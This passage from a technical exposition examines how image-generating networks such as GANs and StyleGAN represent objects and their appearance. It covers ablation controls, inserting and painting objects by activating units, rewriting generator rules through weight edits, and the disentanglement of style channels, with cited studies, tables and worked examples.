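### Units that draw defects

Zeroing any 20 units might damage a picture, and trees might be among the first things to disappear. The closest thing to a control for this possibility is an experiment on visual defects. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that most activated each unit of a layer and marked 20 units whose images had conspicuous flaws, which took about ten minutes. They then generated 10,000 images in which these 20 units were highly active, and set the units to zero.

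They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares a batch of generated pictures with a batch of photographs. An image classifier turns every picture into a list of features, and FID measures how much the two batches differ in the average and spread of those features. Lower values are better.

| Units zeroed | FID | Raters who found the edited image more realistic |
|---|---|---|
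| none | 43.16 | – |
| 20 marked units | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |

Zeroing 20 units evidently need not harm a picture. The shorter account that Bau and colleagues published in 2019 gives different figures for the experiment (52.87 before, 32.11 after, and 52.27 with random units), but the pattern is the same. Zeroing the units also removed the flaws without changing the flawless parts of the picture, so these units control some aspect of a region's look separately from the rest of the scene.

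This control for the tree experiment has two weaknesses. First, the images were chosen because the marked units were highly active in them. The random units may have been nearly inactive in those images, in which case setting them to zero changed little. A fairer comparison would use random units that are equally active. Second, FID is one number for the whole picture, so it might barely have changed even if zeroing 20 random units had replaced a fifth of all trees with convincing lawn. Counting tree pixels after zeroing random sets would show whether this happened, but Bau and colleagues give no such count.

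### Overall damage and damage to one class

A dispute about networks that recognise images turned on the same difference between an overall score and the effect on one class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond to one class matter more than others. For each unit they took its average activity on its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, and on all other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$, and computed

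$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

Morcos and colleagues scored each unit in a network for selectivity, from 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes to 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then set each unit's output to zero and recorded how much worse the network became. A unit's selectivity barely predicted the damage, and in networks trained on a set of small photographs the correlation was negative, at −0.428. They warned that highly selective units may harm a network, and that studying them may mislead researchers.

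Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that removing one unit hardly changes overall accuracy, but they found that it can greatly reduce accuracy on particular categories. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts places into 365 categories. Accuracy averaged over all the categories only went from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls reduced accuracy on the waterfall category by 50%. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone reduced accuracy on at least one category by over 10%.

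Zhou and colleagues also removed units in sets, building each set by repeatedly adding the unit whose removal would most reduce accuracy on a given category. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that category by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random sets of the same size had a negligible effect. The random sets provide a control that the tree experiment lacks, though in a different kind of network.

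How well a unit matches a concept is still an uncertain guide to its importance. In Zhou and colleagues' data, a unit's overlap with a concept predicted its largest effect on any category less well than its class selectivity did. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review from the same year that discussed both papers, reported a correlation of only about 0.22 in absolute value between selectivity and the largest loss in any class. Some highly selective units were critical to one class, but many were unimportant. The 20 units zeroed for best matching trees may therefore have included several that had little effect and missed others that mattered more.

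*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing units from a trained network can show whether the network uses its selective units, but not whether it had to develop them. The paper addressed this by penalising selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), which discusses this work, networks did not need class selectivity, and in some cases it impaired them. If image generators are similar, a generator could draw trees well without any tree units.

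### One tree variable or twenty kinds of tree

In the classifier studied in the 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues, removing the four units most important to the category "ski resort" lowered the accuracy of telling ski resorts from other places from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%, and hardly affected accuracy over all categories. The four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, so the set is specific to ski resorts even though no unit in it represents a ski resort.

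The 20 tree units could be a set of the same sort. Some might serve conifers, some bare winter trees and some green crowns in full leaf. Zeroing all of them would remove every kind of tree, so the set would be invariant to appearance even though each unit stood for trees of a certain look. This would be like switching off all the patterns at once in the generator with forty door patterns. The ACE search is biased towards such sets because it optimises the average effect over many images, and including units for every kind of tree is a good way to raise that average.

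One would tell the two cases apart by sorting the generated trees by kind and zeroing the units in smaller groups. Here are invented results for two groups of ten units.

| Units zeroed | Shared units: conifers lost | Shared units: leafy trees lost | Specialised units: conifers lost | Specialised units: leafy trees lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| 11 to 20 | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
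| 1 to 20 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Zeroing all 20 units gives the same result either way, and this is the only row with a counterpart in the published experiments. If zeroing single units has too little effect because others compensate, the experiment can be reversed by zeroing 19 units, leaving one on, and checking which trees remain.

Even if each unit prefers one kind of tree, the tree variable could still be a direction in the layer's activity. Suppose the later layers add up the activity of all 20 units and draw a tree whenever the total is high. The total is then the tree variable. To test this, an experimenter could take a picture of a conifer, lower the units for conifers and raise those for leafy trees by the same amount, keeping the total the same. If only the total matters, the conifer should stay a conifer. If it turns into a leafy tree, the units specify appearance together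 with class.

The evidence so far comes from Bau and colleagues, who show that a fourth-layer unit matched to trees locates trees of varied appearance. This counts against full specialisation, but it doesn't show what the unit causes the generator to draw. No published study seems to have measured how much of each kind of tree a single unit controls in a generator like this one.

Something close to the rival reading occurs in language models. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer, then kept those that recurred in at least half of the examples. Zeroing a task's recurring neurons damaged performance on that task far more than zeroing another task's recurring neurons did. Yet the recurring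 neurons typically made up only about 4% of the neurons that mattered in any one example. A set of neurons can therefore be specific to addition even though most of the neurons that matter differ from one sum to the next.

Li and Subramani found the opposite for larger parts of the models, namely attention heads and whole blocks of neurons. The parts that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up 78% to 89% of the parts that mattered in any one example, depending on the method. But they were not specific to the task, since zeroing the parts chosen for an unrelated task did about as much damage. Whether something is "the same variable each time" may therefore depend on the size of the parts examined, and the layer's 512 units are just the parts that the generator's design provides.

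### Whether zero is a natural value

Setting a unit to zero may put it in a state that never occurs in normal operation, in which case the picture would show how the network malfunctions rather than how it works. This is less of a worry for any one unit in the DCGAN, because its generator uses a function that sets every negative value to zero. Morcos and colleagues, whose networks used the same function, found that fixing units at their average activity did more damage than fixing them at zero.

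In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, setting a component's output to zero is, by contrast, more disruptive than setting it to its average, as *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found. Every component adds its output to a shared stream of activity, so removing even an irrelevant one can give later components input unlike what they normally receive. Several alternatives to zero are now in use. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares six methods, including the average, the value from another randomly chosen input, and a constant found by optimisation. The choice does not always matter, since Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with averages.

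Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these options on one scale. They take a pair of inputs that differ only in the property of interest, with activity $a$ for the one and $a'$ for the other. Fixing the unit at a value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}, \quad \Delta = a'-a.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the unit as it was, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 gives the unit the value it has on the other input. Suppose a tree unit has an activity of 8 where there is a tree and 2 at the same place without one. Then $m = 5$ and $\Delta = -6$, and fixing the unit at zero is a dose of −1.67, well past the "no tree" activity. If the unit's average over all images is 3, fixing it there is a dose of −0.67, which doesn't reach the "no tree" activity. Ablation methods may therefore differ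 partly because they change the unit's activity by different amounts. Setting the tree units to the activity they have in a picture without trees would be a cleaner experiment than either method.

Twenty zeros at a position where all the other units still carry signs of a tree may be a very unusual combination, even if zero is an ordinary value for every unit. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a network whose natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on the disc's edge. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from its centre, even though each coordinate is within its normal range.

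Grant and colleagues show that common interventions often push activity outside its natural range. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the change, but harmful if it activates a pathway that normally plays no part. Such a pathway can even produce exactly the result the experimenter expected. The churches still look realistic without trees, which makes gross malfunction unlikely, but the walls behind the trees could still have come from a process that never runs when the generator works normally.

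### Compensation and selection

When a part of a network is missing, others may appear to take over its work. Researchers have seen this repeatedly in language models and call it self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues studied it in four models that judged whether statements were true. One or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Of the 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 68 responded to the dose in a straight line,

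$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $E$ is how much the direction supports the verdict. For 52 of them $\gamma$ was negative: the more strongly the main neurons supported the verdict, the more these directions opposed it. Weakening the main neurons weakened the opposition. Nothing had to switch on to replace what was lost.

If image generators contain such counterweights, some tables may have remained after ablation because later units stopped suppressing them. This third possible explanation of the failures, besides default weights and backups, can be tested separately. A counterweight already has an effect in the intact network, so zeroing it in an ordinary conference room should make the tables larger. Under all three explanations, ablation understates the units' normal effect, which casts doubt on the failures with tables and bedroom windows but hardly on the successes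 with trees and people.

An effect is also less surprising when researchers chose the units for having it, as they did with the sets from the ACE search. They used the same segmentation network to guide the search and to score the outcome. The search could therefore, in principle, find units that make trees unrecognisable to the network without removing them, though the pictures do show trees vanishing. The best-known figure, the loss of 53.3% of tree pixels, comes from 20 units chosen without the search, because they matched trees best in the unmodified pictures.

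The objection is stronger against methods that retrain the chosen neurons. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) selects neurons related to a concept and adjusts them until the model no longer draws it, which gave an erasure score of 96.83. Adjusting the same number of randomly chosen neurons still gave 67.11, and roughly matching the number of adjustable weights instead gave 74.47. Training can evidently suppress a concept through neurons that have no special connection with it, so successful erasure does not show where the model represents the concept. Zeroing the selected neurons' weights, which involves no such training, gave an erasure score of 87.50. However, the match between ordinary prompts and their pictures fell to 21.47, compared with 24.57 after retraining, so the model evidently used those neurons for other pictures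 too.

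## Adding objects by switching units on

Researchers can examine the appearance of a door they add to an image, but deleting a door leaves nothing to examine. Adding objects can therefore test whether the units that produce an object also determine its appearance.

In their 2018 study, Bau and colleagues took the 20 fourth-layer units with the largest causal effect on doors in a generator of church images. They forced these units to fixed values at one of the 64 positions in the layer's grid and left all other activity unchanged. As in the search for those units, each fixed value was an average over positions with doors, weighted toward positions that a door covered more fully.

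The published pictures show five buildings. The same values were inserted in each case, but the doors differed in size, orientation, material and style, and each suited its building. One church already had a door, which became larger. That case is weaker evidence about appearance because the door already had its look before the experiment.

### The same values, different doors

The result supports an argument about where a door's look comes from:

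1. The 20 units had the same values at the chosen position in every building.
2. The later layers apply the same weights every time, so two different doors require two different inputs to those layers.
3. The doors differed in size, orientation, material and style.
4. Therefore the differences came from activity outside the 20 inserted values, and the later layers turned that activity into the look of each door.

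The picture after insertion is $f(k, r_{\text{rest}})$. Since $k$ never changes, only $r_{\text{rest}}$ can explain why one door is stone and another wood. The argument is valid, and its first two premises follow from how the experiment and the network work. The third premise, that the doors match their buildings, is supported only by a few pictures of one object class, because Bau and colleagues did not measure how well they matched.

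The conclusion covers only the differences between the doors. Features the doors share could still come from the 20 units. These units might specify an average church door, perhaps brown with a rounded top, which the later layers stretch and recolour to fit the wall.

A more serious problem is that the inserted values are averages. Suppose ten of the units are for wooden doors and ten are for stone-framed ones, and each has an activity of 8 when the generator draws its kind of door and 0 when it draws the other. If both kinds are equally common, every unit's average is 4. Inserting these averages half-activates both groups, so the later layers could draw whichever kind suits the wall. The doors would then match their buildings even though every unit was specific to one material, because averaging would have removed the information about appearance that the units normally carry.

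A stricter test is to set the units to the values they have in one particular object. If the values from a stone door produced a stone door in a wooden barn, the units would encode the material. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, ran a similar test with domes, grass and trees. They took the units linked to a class, computed each unit's average positive activity in a reference picture, and inserted those values into another picture. The look of the inserted objects changed with the reference picture. Domes changed in shape but not in colour, and trees varied more than domes.

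So the units that make a dome appear also affect its shape, which counts against a clean separation of object from appearance. The dome's colour seems to come from elsewhere. However, two reference pictures might produce differently shaped domes at least partly because the units are more active in one of them. Bau and colleagues also multiplied all the values from one reference picture by a common factor, and this changed the objects too. Scaling the values from every reference picture to the same total would show whether the pattern across units also matters.

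An inserted object can fit its surroundings even if the inserted activity includes information about its appearance. *Semantic Pyramid for Image Generation* (2020) describes a generator that makes pictures from the feature maps of an image classifier. Users can paste the activity for a particular object into one of the classifier's more abstract layers, and the object can change to fit the new scene while remaining the same kind of thing. Because the pasted activity came from one individual object, it presumably included some information about how that object looked.

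The differences between the church doors could come from the other 492 units at the door's position or from neighbouring positions. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) report an experiment that makes the first source more likely. They rendered small patches of a layer's activity with everything around them set to zero. From the fourth layer on in Progressive GANs, a patch usually produced the same object alone as it did in the full picture, so much of what determines an object is present at its own position. At a position on a stone wall, units outside the door set may already specify stone, and the new door could take its material from them.

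### Places where no door appears

In 2020, Bau and colleagues tried to add a door at each of 64 positions in 10,000 random church images. They chose the 20 units that best overlapped with doors, forced each one to a level it exceeds only 1% of the time, and counted the new door pixels with a segmentation network. Doors were easy to add on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but nearly impossible to add in trees or sky. The 2018 experiment had found the same pattern with different units and values, so neither the choice of units nor the choice of values explains it.

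The count may be somewhat biased. The segmentation network was trained on photographs in which doors are in walls, so it might not label a door-shaped patch of sky as a door. But this bias can't explain the whole pattern, because no new door is visible in a published picture where the researchers activated the door units on a tree.

To trace the signal through the later layers, Bau and colleagues switched on the same 20 units at a sample of positions. They divided the change in each later unit's activity by that unit's usual magnitude, then averaged the results over each layer. The average change rose to a peak at layer 12. In layer 14, it was larger when the units were switched on near a building than near trees or sky. In their shorter account of the work, they conclude that later layers can prevent a door from appearing where it doesn't fit the context.

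This measure captures how much the activity changes, but not what the changed activity represents. A large change at layer 12 could be a door taking shape or an adjustment to the wall around it. The measure also can't distinguish between two explanations of the empty sky. Sky activity may suppress doors, or a door may need activity that only a wall provides. With $D$ for the door signal, $S$ for the sky signal and $W$ for the wall signal, the later layers might draw a door under either of these conditions:

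$$D - S > \text{threshold} \qquad \text{or} \qquad D \times W > \text{threshold}.$$

In the first case, a strong enough door signal or a weak enough sky signal would produce a door in the sky. In the second, no door signal would be strong enough where $W$ is zero. Bau and colleagues did not determine which case is right. They end the 2018 paper by asking why a door can't go in the sky and how later layers suppress the signal.

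Activity at neighbouring positions may also affect whether a door appears. The search for causal units skipped places where even setting all 512 units to their door averages would not produce a door. If most of the sky fails this check, replacing all the activity at one position is not enough, and activity at the positions around it must prevent the door. The patches that still produced their usual objects with nothing around them also suggest that the sky suppresses the door, rather than that the door fails to appear because there is no wall. However, those patches came from objects that the generator had drawn normally, so they may have contained more than the average activity for a door.

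### Whether the units still mean "door"

Switching on a set of "door" units can add a door to a brick wall, but according to Bau and colleagues, it typically has no effect in the sky or on a tree. The surroundings thus affect whether the units add an object, but not what kind of object they add. The label "door" would be much less justified if the same units produced clouds in the sky and branches in trees.

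The units may instead represent something narrower than a door, such as an opening that reaches the ground. This would help explain why it is so easy to insert doors where there are windows. A window already has a frame and a dark interior, so making it longer may be enough to turn it into a door. Doors are also easy to insert into brick, so the units can't depend entirely on an existing opening. One could compare the two interpretations by counting the gates, arches and longer windows that appear after an insertion, but the published counts include only doors.

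The meaning of high activity in these units might also depend on the layer. In the fourth layer, it could represent a possible door, which later layers may or may not produce. That description would be wrong in a layer near the output, because by then a patch of sky can no longer become a door. Labeling a fourth-layer unit "door" is therefore a claim about what the unit contributes to the picture under suitable conditions.

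### Painting with units

GANPaint, an interactive tool by the same researchers, lets people try such insertions. Each button represents a class, such as "door" or "dome", and controls 20 units. A brush stroke forces those units on at the chosen positions, and erasing sets them to zero. In one published example, a user paints a dome onto a church. The dome replaces the steeple, and the later layers blend it into the rest of the building.

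Because users choose the positions, GANPaint is a tougher test than a few selected pictures, though it does not produce a success rate. It also shows the method's limits. According to the web page for *GAN Dissection*, there are many places where GANPaint, unlike an ordinary paint program, will not draw a door.

Editing a photograph takes more work, since the generator must first reproduce it. The version in *Semantic Photo Manipulation* searches for fourth-layer activity $r$ that yields a similar picture. It then applies the user's strokes as

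$$r_{\text{edited}} = (1-\alpha_c)\odot r + \alpha_c \odot (s\,p_c),$$

where $\alpha_c$ is 1 for the units of class $c$ at the painted positions and 0 elsewhere, $p_c$ contains their average values for that class, and $s$ sets the strength. Setting $s$ to zero erases the object. The reproduction usually gets details of the photograph wrong, so a small extra network adjusts the activity of the later layers until everything outside the strokes matches. The early layers stay as they were.

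Bau and colleagues could add and remove objects in photographs outside the generator's training data, even after adjusting its later layers to fit each photograph. The fourth-layer units kept their function while the fine detail changed. This supports the idea that the middle layers determine the object and the later layers determine its surface, but only weakly, because a penalty kept the adjustments small.

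They also asked 206 online workers to compare the method with standard ways of blending an object into a photograph, collecting 1,200 judgements for each. The workers preferred the best alternative in 47.2% of comparisons and simple colour matching in 16.8%. Every method blended the same generated object, so these figures measure how well it was blended, not whether the units represent objects.

Some edits failed in the same way as the ablations. When a user tried to erase all the chairs from a room, distorted pieces resembling chair legs remained. The church generator also left out people and vehicles when it reproduced photographs, which suggests that it had no good way to represent them.

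Inserting an object can also change distant parts of the image. In a generator of kitchen images, adding a window to a wall by changing only the window units also made reflections appear on shiny tabletops, and removing the window removed them. A strict test of specificity would count the reflections as a side effect, but they would also appear in a real kitchen.

### Changing a rule in every picture

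When attempts to put doors in the sky failed, Bau looked for the rule behind the failures. In MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art*, he compares this rule to an "if" statement in a program. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* describes a way to change such rules by editing a generator's weights. Bau (2020) compares using the painting tool to editing one record in a database, and using the new method to editing the program itself.

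The method treats one layer as an associative memory, a store that returns a value when given a key. A key $k$ is the activity of all units at one position before the layer, and the value $v$ is the small patch of activity the layer produces in response. For example, the key might stand for the top of a tower and the value for a pointed roof. If we ignore some nonlinear steps, the layer multiplies the key by its weight matrix $W$, so $v \approx Wk$.

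To give a key $k_*$ a new value without disturbing the others more than necessary, Bau and colleagues derive the update

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda d^{\top}, \qquad d = C^{-1}k_*.$$

The matrix $C$ records which patterns of activity are common among the existing keys, and the vector $\Lambda$ sets how the output changes. For any key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda(d^{\top}k)$, so it stays the same for keys at right angles to $d$.

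Suppose a layer has only two kinds of key, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the first is four times as common as the second. Up to a constant factor, $C$ is then a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. For a new key $k_* = (1,1)$, the direction is $d = (0.25, 1)$. The output for $k_*$ changes by $1.25\Lambda$. The output for the common key changes by $0.25\Lambda$, a fifth as much, and the output for the rare key changes by $\Lambda$, four-fifths as much. If $d$ were $k_*$ instead, both would change half as much as the output for $k_*$. The formula therefore reduces the effect on the common key but increases it on the rare one.

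Real layers have nonlinear steps, so the method finds $\Lambda$ by optimisation, but it still limits the change to the direction $d$ or a few such directions. Users specify an edit by copying and pasting. In one example, a user copied a rider's helmet, pasted it onto a horse's head and marked the heads of four horses to show where the rule should apply. The edited generator, a newer design called StyleGAN2, then drew hats on horses of various shapes, sizes and poses, although the training photographs included no horses with hats.

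A similar edit gave horses longer tails. The colour and shape of each tail, and the way other things covered it, still varied to suit the horse. The constant-cause argument applies here too, except that the change is to the weights and affects every picture. The result suggests some direction in the layer's activity marks the relevant part of a horse across differences in colour and pose. The evidence is selective, though, because the 12 pairs of pictures shown for each edit were chosen from 1,000 as the best matches to the edited direction.

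The tests on domes used 10,000 church images and provide firmer evidence. Bau and colleagues replaced domes with spires in one edit and with trees in another, then compared their method with less restricted changes to the weights. The table gives the share of dome pixels that received the target label and the amount of change outside the domes. The change is measured as a distance between pictures, computed from the features of an image classifier, where 0 means no difference.

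| Weights changed | Dome to spire: pixels relabelled | Dome to spire: change elsewhere | Dome to tree: pixels relabelled | Dome to tree: change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, restricted directions | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| All layers | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 |

Adjusting all the weights fitted the few examples but did not generalise well, and it altered the rest of the picture. With the same examples, the restricted edit changed most domes, which would be surprising if each kind of dome had an unrelated pattern. But the 92.0% overstates how many spires there were, because a former dome counted as a success if the segmentation network labelled it "building", even if it had become a flat roof. The edit also used ten directions, while the change from domes to trees used one and succeeded on fewer than half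 of the pixels. These results fit a small group of directions for domes better than a single "dome" variable.

Online workers made 1,000 comparisons for each alternative method. They judged the spire pictures made by adjusting all the weights more realistic than those from the restricted edit only 27.1% of the time. They preferred the original pictures with domes 63.8% of the time, so the restricted edit did reduce realism somewhat. A third edit, which made faces smile, barely reduced realism, since workers preferred the originals in 50.9% of comparisons. However, it raised the share of smiling faces only from 78.4% to 84.4%.

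An experiment on watermarks compared directions with single units. In 1,000 pictures, the church generator drew 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing the 30 units most closely linked to watermarks removed all the ones in the middle but left 6 at the bottom. Zeroing 60 units left 4 and began to distort the churches. A change in a single direction removed every watermark and hardly affected the rest of the picture, even though its target was a picture cleaned by zeroing 30 units. At least for watermarks, then, a direction described the variable better than any set of units tested.

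An edit in three directions removed eyeglasses of various shapes from faces, but it left the side pieces of some frames and the distortion from the lenses. The generator apparently did not represent the glasses and their visual effects as one thing. MIT News also reports that some rules could not be edited at all.

Bau and colleagues were able to edit the link between windows and reflections. They generated 15 kitchens twice, once with the window units on and once with them off, and marked the surfaces far from the windows where the reflected light differed. They then searched for a change in one direction of one layer that would swap the bright and dark surfaces. In the edited generator, adding a window made the tabletops darker instead of brighter, and the generator could still draw both windows and tables. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) later adapted the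 method to networks that recognise images.

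## Changing layers and channels in style-based generators

The generators in the dissection studies receive their random numbers only at the first layer, so an experimenter can't give the later layers a different input from the earlier ones. StyleGAN (2019) and its successor StyleGAN2 feed a code into every layer. An experimenter can therefore change the code for the late layers alone and see whether the objects stay the same while their surfaces change.

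### How the code enters every layer

A small mapping network first turns the random numbers $z$ into a second code, $w$. The main network starts from a grid of learned values that is the same for every picture. At each layer $\ell$, a linear formula turns $w$ into one number per unit, and that number scales the unit's whole feature map:

$$s^{(\ell)} = M^{(\ell)} w + b^{(\ell)}, \qquad A_c \;\to\; s_c^{(\ell)} A_c.$$

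Here $A_c$ is the feature map of unit $c$, and the numbers $s_c^{(\ell)}$ are the style channels. The mechanism comes from methods that repaint a photograph in another style, but the name is misleading because StyleGAN's style channels also determine shapes and objects. Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020) explain in *Editing in Style* that the style at one layer determines the content at the next.

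A style channel is a single number applied to the entire image, but its effect can still be local. If a unit's map is 5 on the bed and 0 everywhere else, doubling the style channel gives 10 on the bed and leaves the zeros unchanged.

Researchers work with four versions of the code. The sizes below are for a StyleGAN2 model that makes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels.

| Space | What it contains | Size |
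|---|---|---|
| Z | the random numbers | 512 |
| W | the output of the mapping network, shared by all layers | 512 |
| W+ | a separate $w$ for each of the 18 layers | 9,216 |
| S (StyleSpace) | all the style channels | 9,088 |

Of the 9,088 style channels, 6,048 scale feature maps inside the network. The other 3,040 act where the network converts feature maps into colours.

In normal operation, S contains no more information than W, because the network computes all 9,088 channels from 512 numbers. Changing one channel while keeping the other 9,087 fixed almost always gives a combination that no $w$ could produce. Grant and colleagues illustrated this problem with the disc. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, saw signs of it when they searched for codes that reproduce real photographs. Searching in S gave the most accurate copies, but edits to them often looked unnatural.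 Searching in W gave the least accurate copies but the most natural edits.

Training may itself encourage the layers to specialize. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes how StyleGAN's training sometimes feeds one code $w_1$ to the layers up to a random point and another code $w_2$ to the rest, so the early and late layers have to work with codes from different pictures. But this can't be the whole explanation, since *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) found that codes could be mixed quite reliably in a later design trained without this step.

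### Moving a concept at chosen layers

Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, tested which layers control which properties of a room. They trained a StyleGAN on a mixture of bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms, with 500,000 photographs of each. To find a direction for "indoor lighting", for example, they generated 500,000 images and scored each with a classifier for indoor lighting. They then fitted a flat boundary between the codes of the 2,000 highest-scoring and the 2,000 lowest-scoring images. The direction $n_i$ at right angles to the boundary is the candidate for concept $i$.

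The method then moves new codes along $n_i$ by a fixed step $\lambda$ and scores the resulting images again. With $G$ for the generator, $F_i$ for the classifier and $K = 1{,}000$ images,

$$\Delta s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\!\big(F_i(G(z^k + \lambda n_i)) - F_i(G(z^k)),\, 0\big).$$

The second scoring is necessary because one can almost always find a boundary. In a bedroom generator, a boundary for "railroad" separated high-scoring from low-scoring codes with 72.3% accuracy, although bedrooms have no railways. The formula is also biased, because it counts increases and ignores decreases, so small values are weak evidence of an effect. For example, if a move raises the score by 0.2 in half the images and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half, the average change is zero but $\Delta s_i$ is 0.1.

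To test the layers, Yang and colleagues applied the move at only some of the 14. Layout responded most to moves at layers 0 and 1, room category at layers 2 to 5, attributes such as lighting at layers 6 to 11, and colour scheme at layers 12 and 13. They also asked 20 people to choose the most suitable layers for changing each concept, using 500 generated images.

| Concept | Layers 0–1 | Layers 2–5 | Layers 6–11 | Layers 12–13 |
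|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Objects | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Attributes | 0% | 5% | 85% | 5% |
| Colour scheme | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |

The published figures for attributes add up to only 95%. "Objects" here means the category of the room. Yang and colleagues changed living rooms to bedrooms and then to dining rooms, and segmented 500 images before and after each change. In the first change, sofas tended to become beds and pillows. In the second, beds became tables and chairs. Floors and ceilings mostly stayed.

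Dissection had found this order by matching units to labels, and interventions confirmed it. Moving the code towards more indoor lighting at all layers also changed the furniture, but the same move at layers 6 to 11 alone changed the lighting and left the furniture in place. Changing the category at the middle layers kept the layout and the lighting. These results come close to a double dissociation between the objects in a room and its lighting, though the evidence is mostly example pictures.

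Another experiment shows that the separation depends on the layers as much as on the directions. Yang and colleagues moved the code at layers 0 and 1 along the directions for layout, category, lighting and colour in turn, and only the layout changed each time. A direction for "indoor lighting" in W therefore doesn't represent lighting on its own, because its effect depends on which layers receive it.

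Lighting is a global property. The paper's closest result on local appearance is an edit at the attribute layers that turned cloth furniture into wooden furniture. But the edit changed many channels at once, so it might have raised one channel for wooden beds and another for wooden tables, with no channel for wood in general. The change from sofas to beds also doesn't show whether the generator represents an object separately from its appearance, because the comparison tracked the objects' labels and not whether a new bed kept the colour of the old sofa.

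### Measuring which code is best disentangled

Wu and colleagues compared the four codes with a measure called DCI, short for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They trained a simple model to predict attributes of an image, such as "smiling", from the numbers in the code. Disentanglement is 1 if each number helps predict at most one attribute. Completeness is 1 if each attribute is predicted from at most one number. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

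Suppose a code has three numbers, two related only to smiling and one only to eyeglasses. Its disentanglement is perfect, but its completeness is not, because smiling depends on two numbers. If instead one number related to both smiling and eyeglasses, and no other number related to either, completeness would be perfect and disentanglement poor.

For the comparison, Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and scored them with 40 classifiers. They kept the 31 attributes for which both outcomes were reasonably common. For each attribute, they used only the highest-scoring 2% and lowest-scoring 2% of faces.

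| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

They scored W+ separately, on images made by giving each layer an unrelated $w$. Those images looked less natural, and only 25 of the attributes appeared in them often enough. The disentanglement scores on these images were 0.54 for W+ and 0.63 for S, and they can't be compared with the scores in the table.

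The low informativeness of Z doesn't mean that Z lacks the information, only that a simple model can't easily read the attributes from it.

However, DCI is a poor test of whether objects are represented separately from their appearance. Many of the attributes combine an object with a property, such as "gray hair", "black hair" and "big nose". A code with one number for gray hair and another for black hair would score perfectly on these two attributes, even if it had no variable for "gray" that also applied to a beard or a coat.

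The classifiers can also make the code seem less disentangled than it is. Wu and colleagues found that the lipstick classifier could miss lipstick on a man, presumably because few men in its training data wore any. If most of the faces with the highest lipstick scores are women, a number in the code that controls gender will also help predict lipstick.

### Channels that act on one object

To find out where each style channel acts, Wu and colleagues computed how strongly a small change in the channel would alter each cell of a 32 by 32 grid over the image. For each type of region, such as hair or mouth, they selected the most strongly affected cells, taking as many as the region filled, and measured how much these cells overlapped with the region. They repeated this for 1,000 images. A channel counted as local if one type of region had the largest overlap in more than half of the images,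 and in at least twice as many as any other type.

| Model | Channels that scale feature maps | Local channels | Regions affected most often (share of local channels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 (30.9%) | clothes (34.9%), hair (21%) |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 (15.3%) | windows (33.1%), wheels (27.3%) |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 (7.8%) | bed (27.6%) |

Most of the local channels were in the middle layers, and they were quite specific. Four channels for the ear included separate controls for whether the ear is visible, what shape it has and whether it has an earring. A local channel may therefore add or remove something, such as an earring, instead of changing how it looks.

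Some of the difference between the models may come from where objects appear in the training photographs. The photographs of faces are aligned, so a channel that always acts near the top of the picture would usually affect hair. Beds appear in more varied places, so the 421 channels of the bedroom model are stronger evidence that a channel can act on an object wherever it appears.

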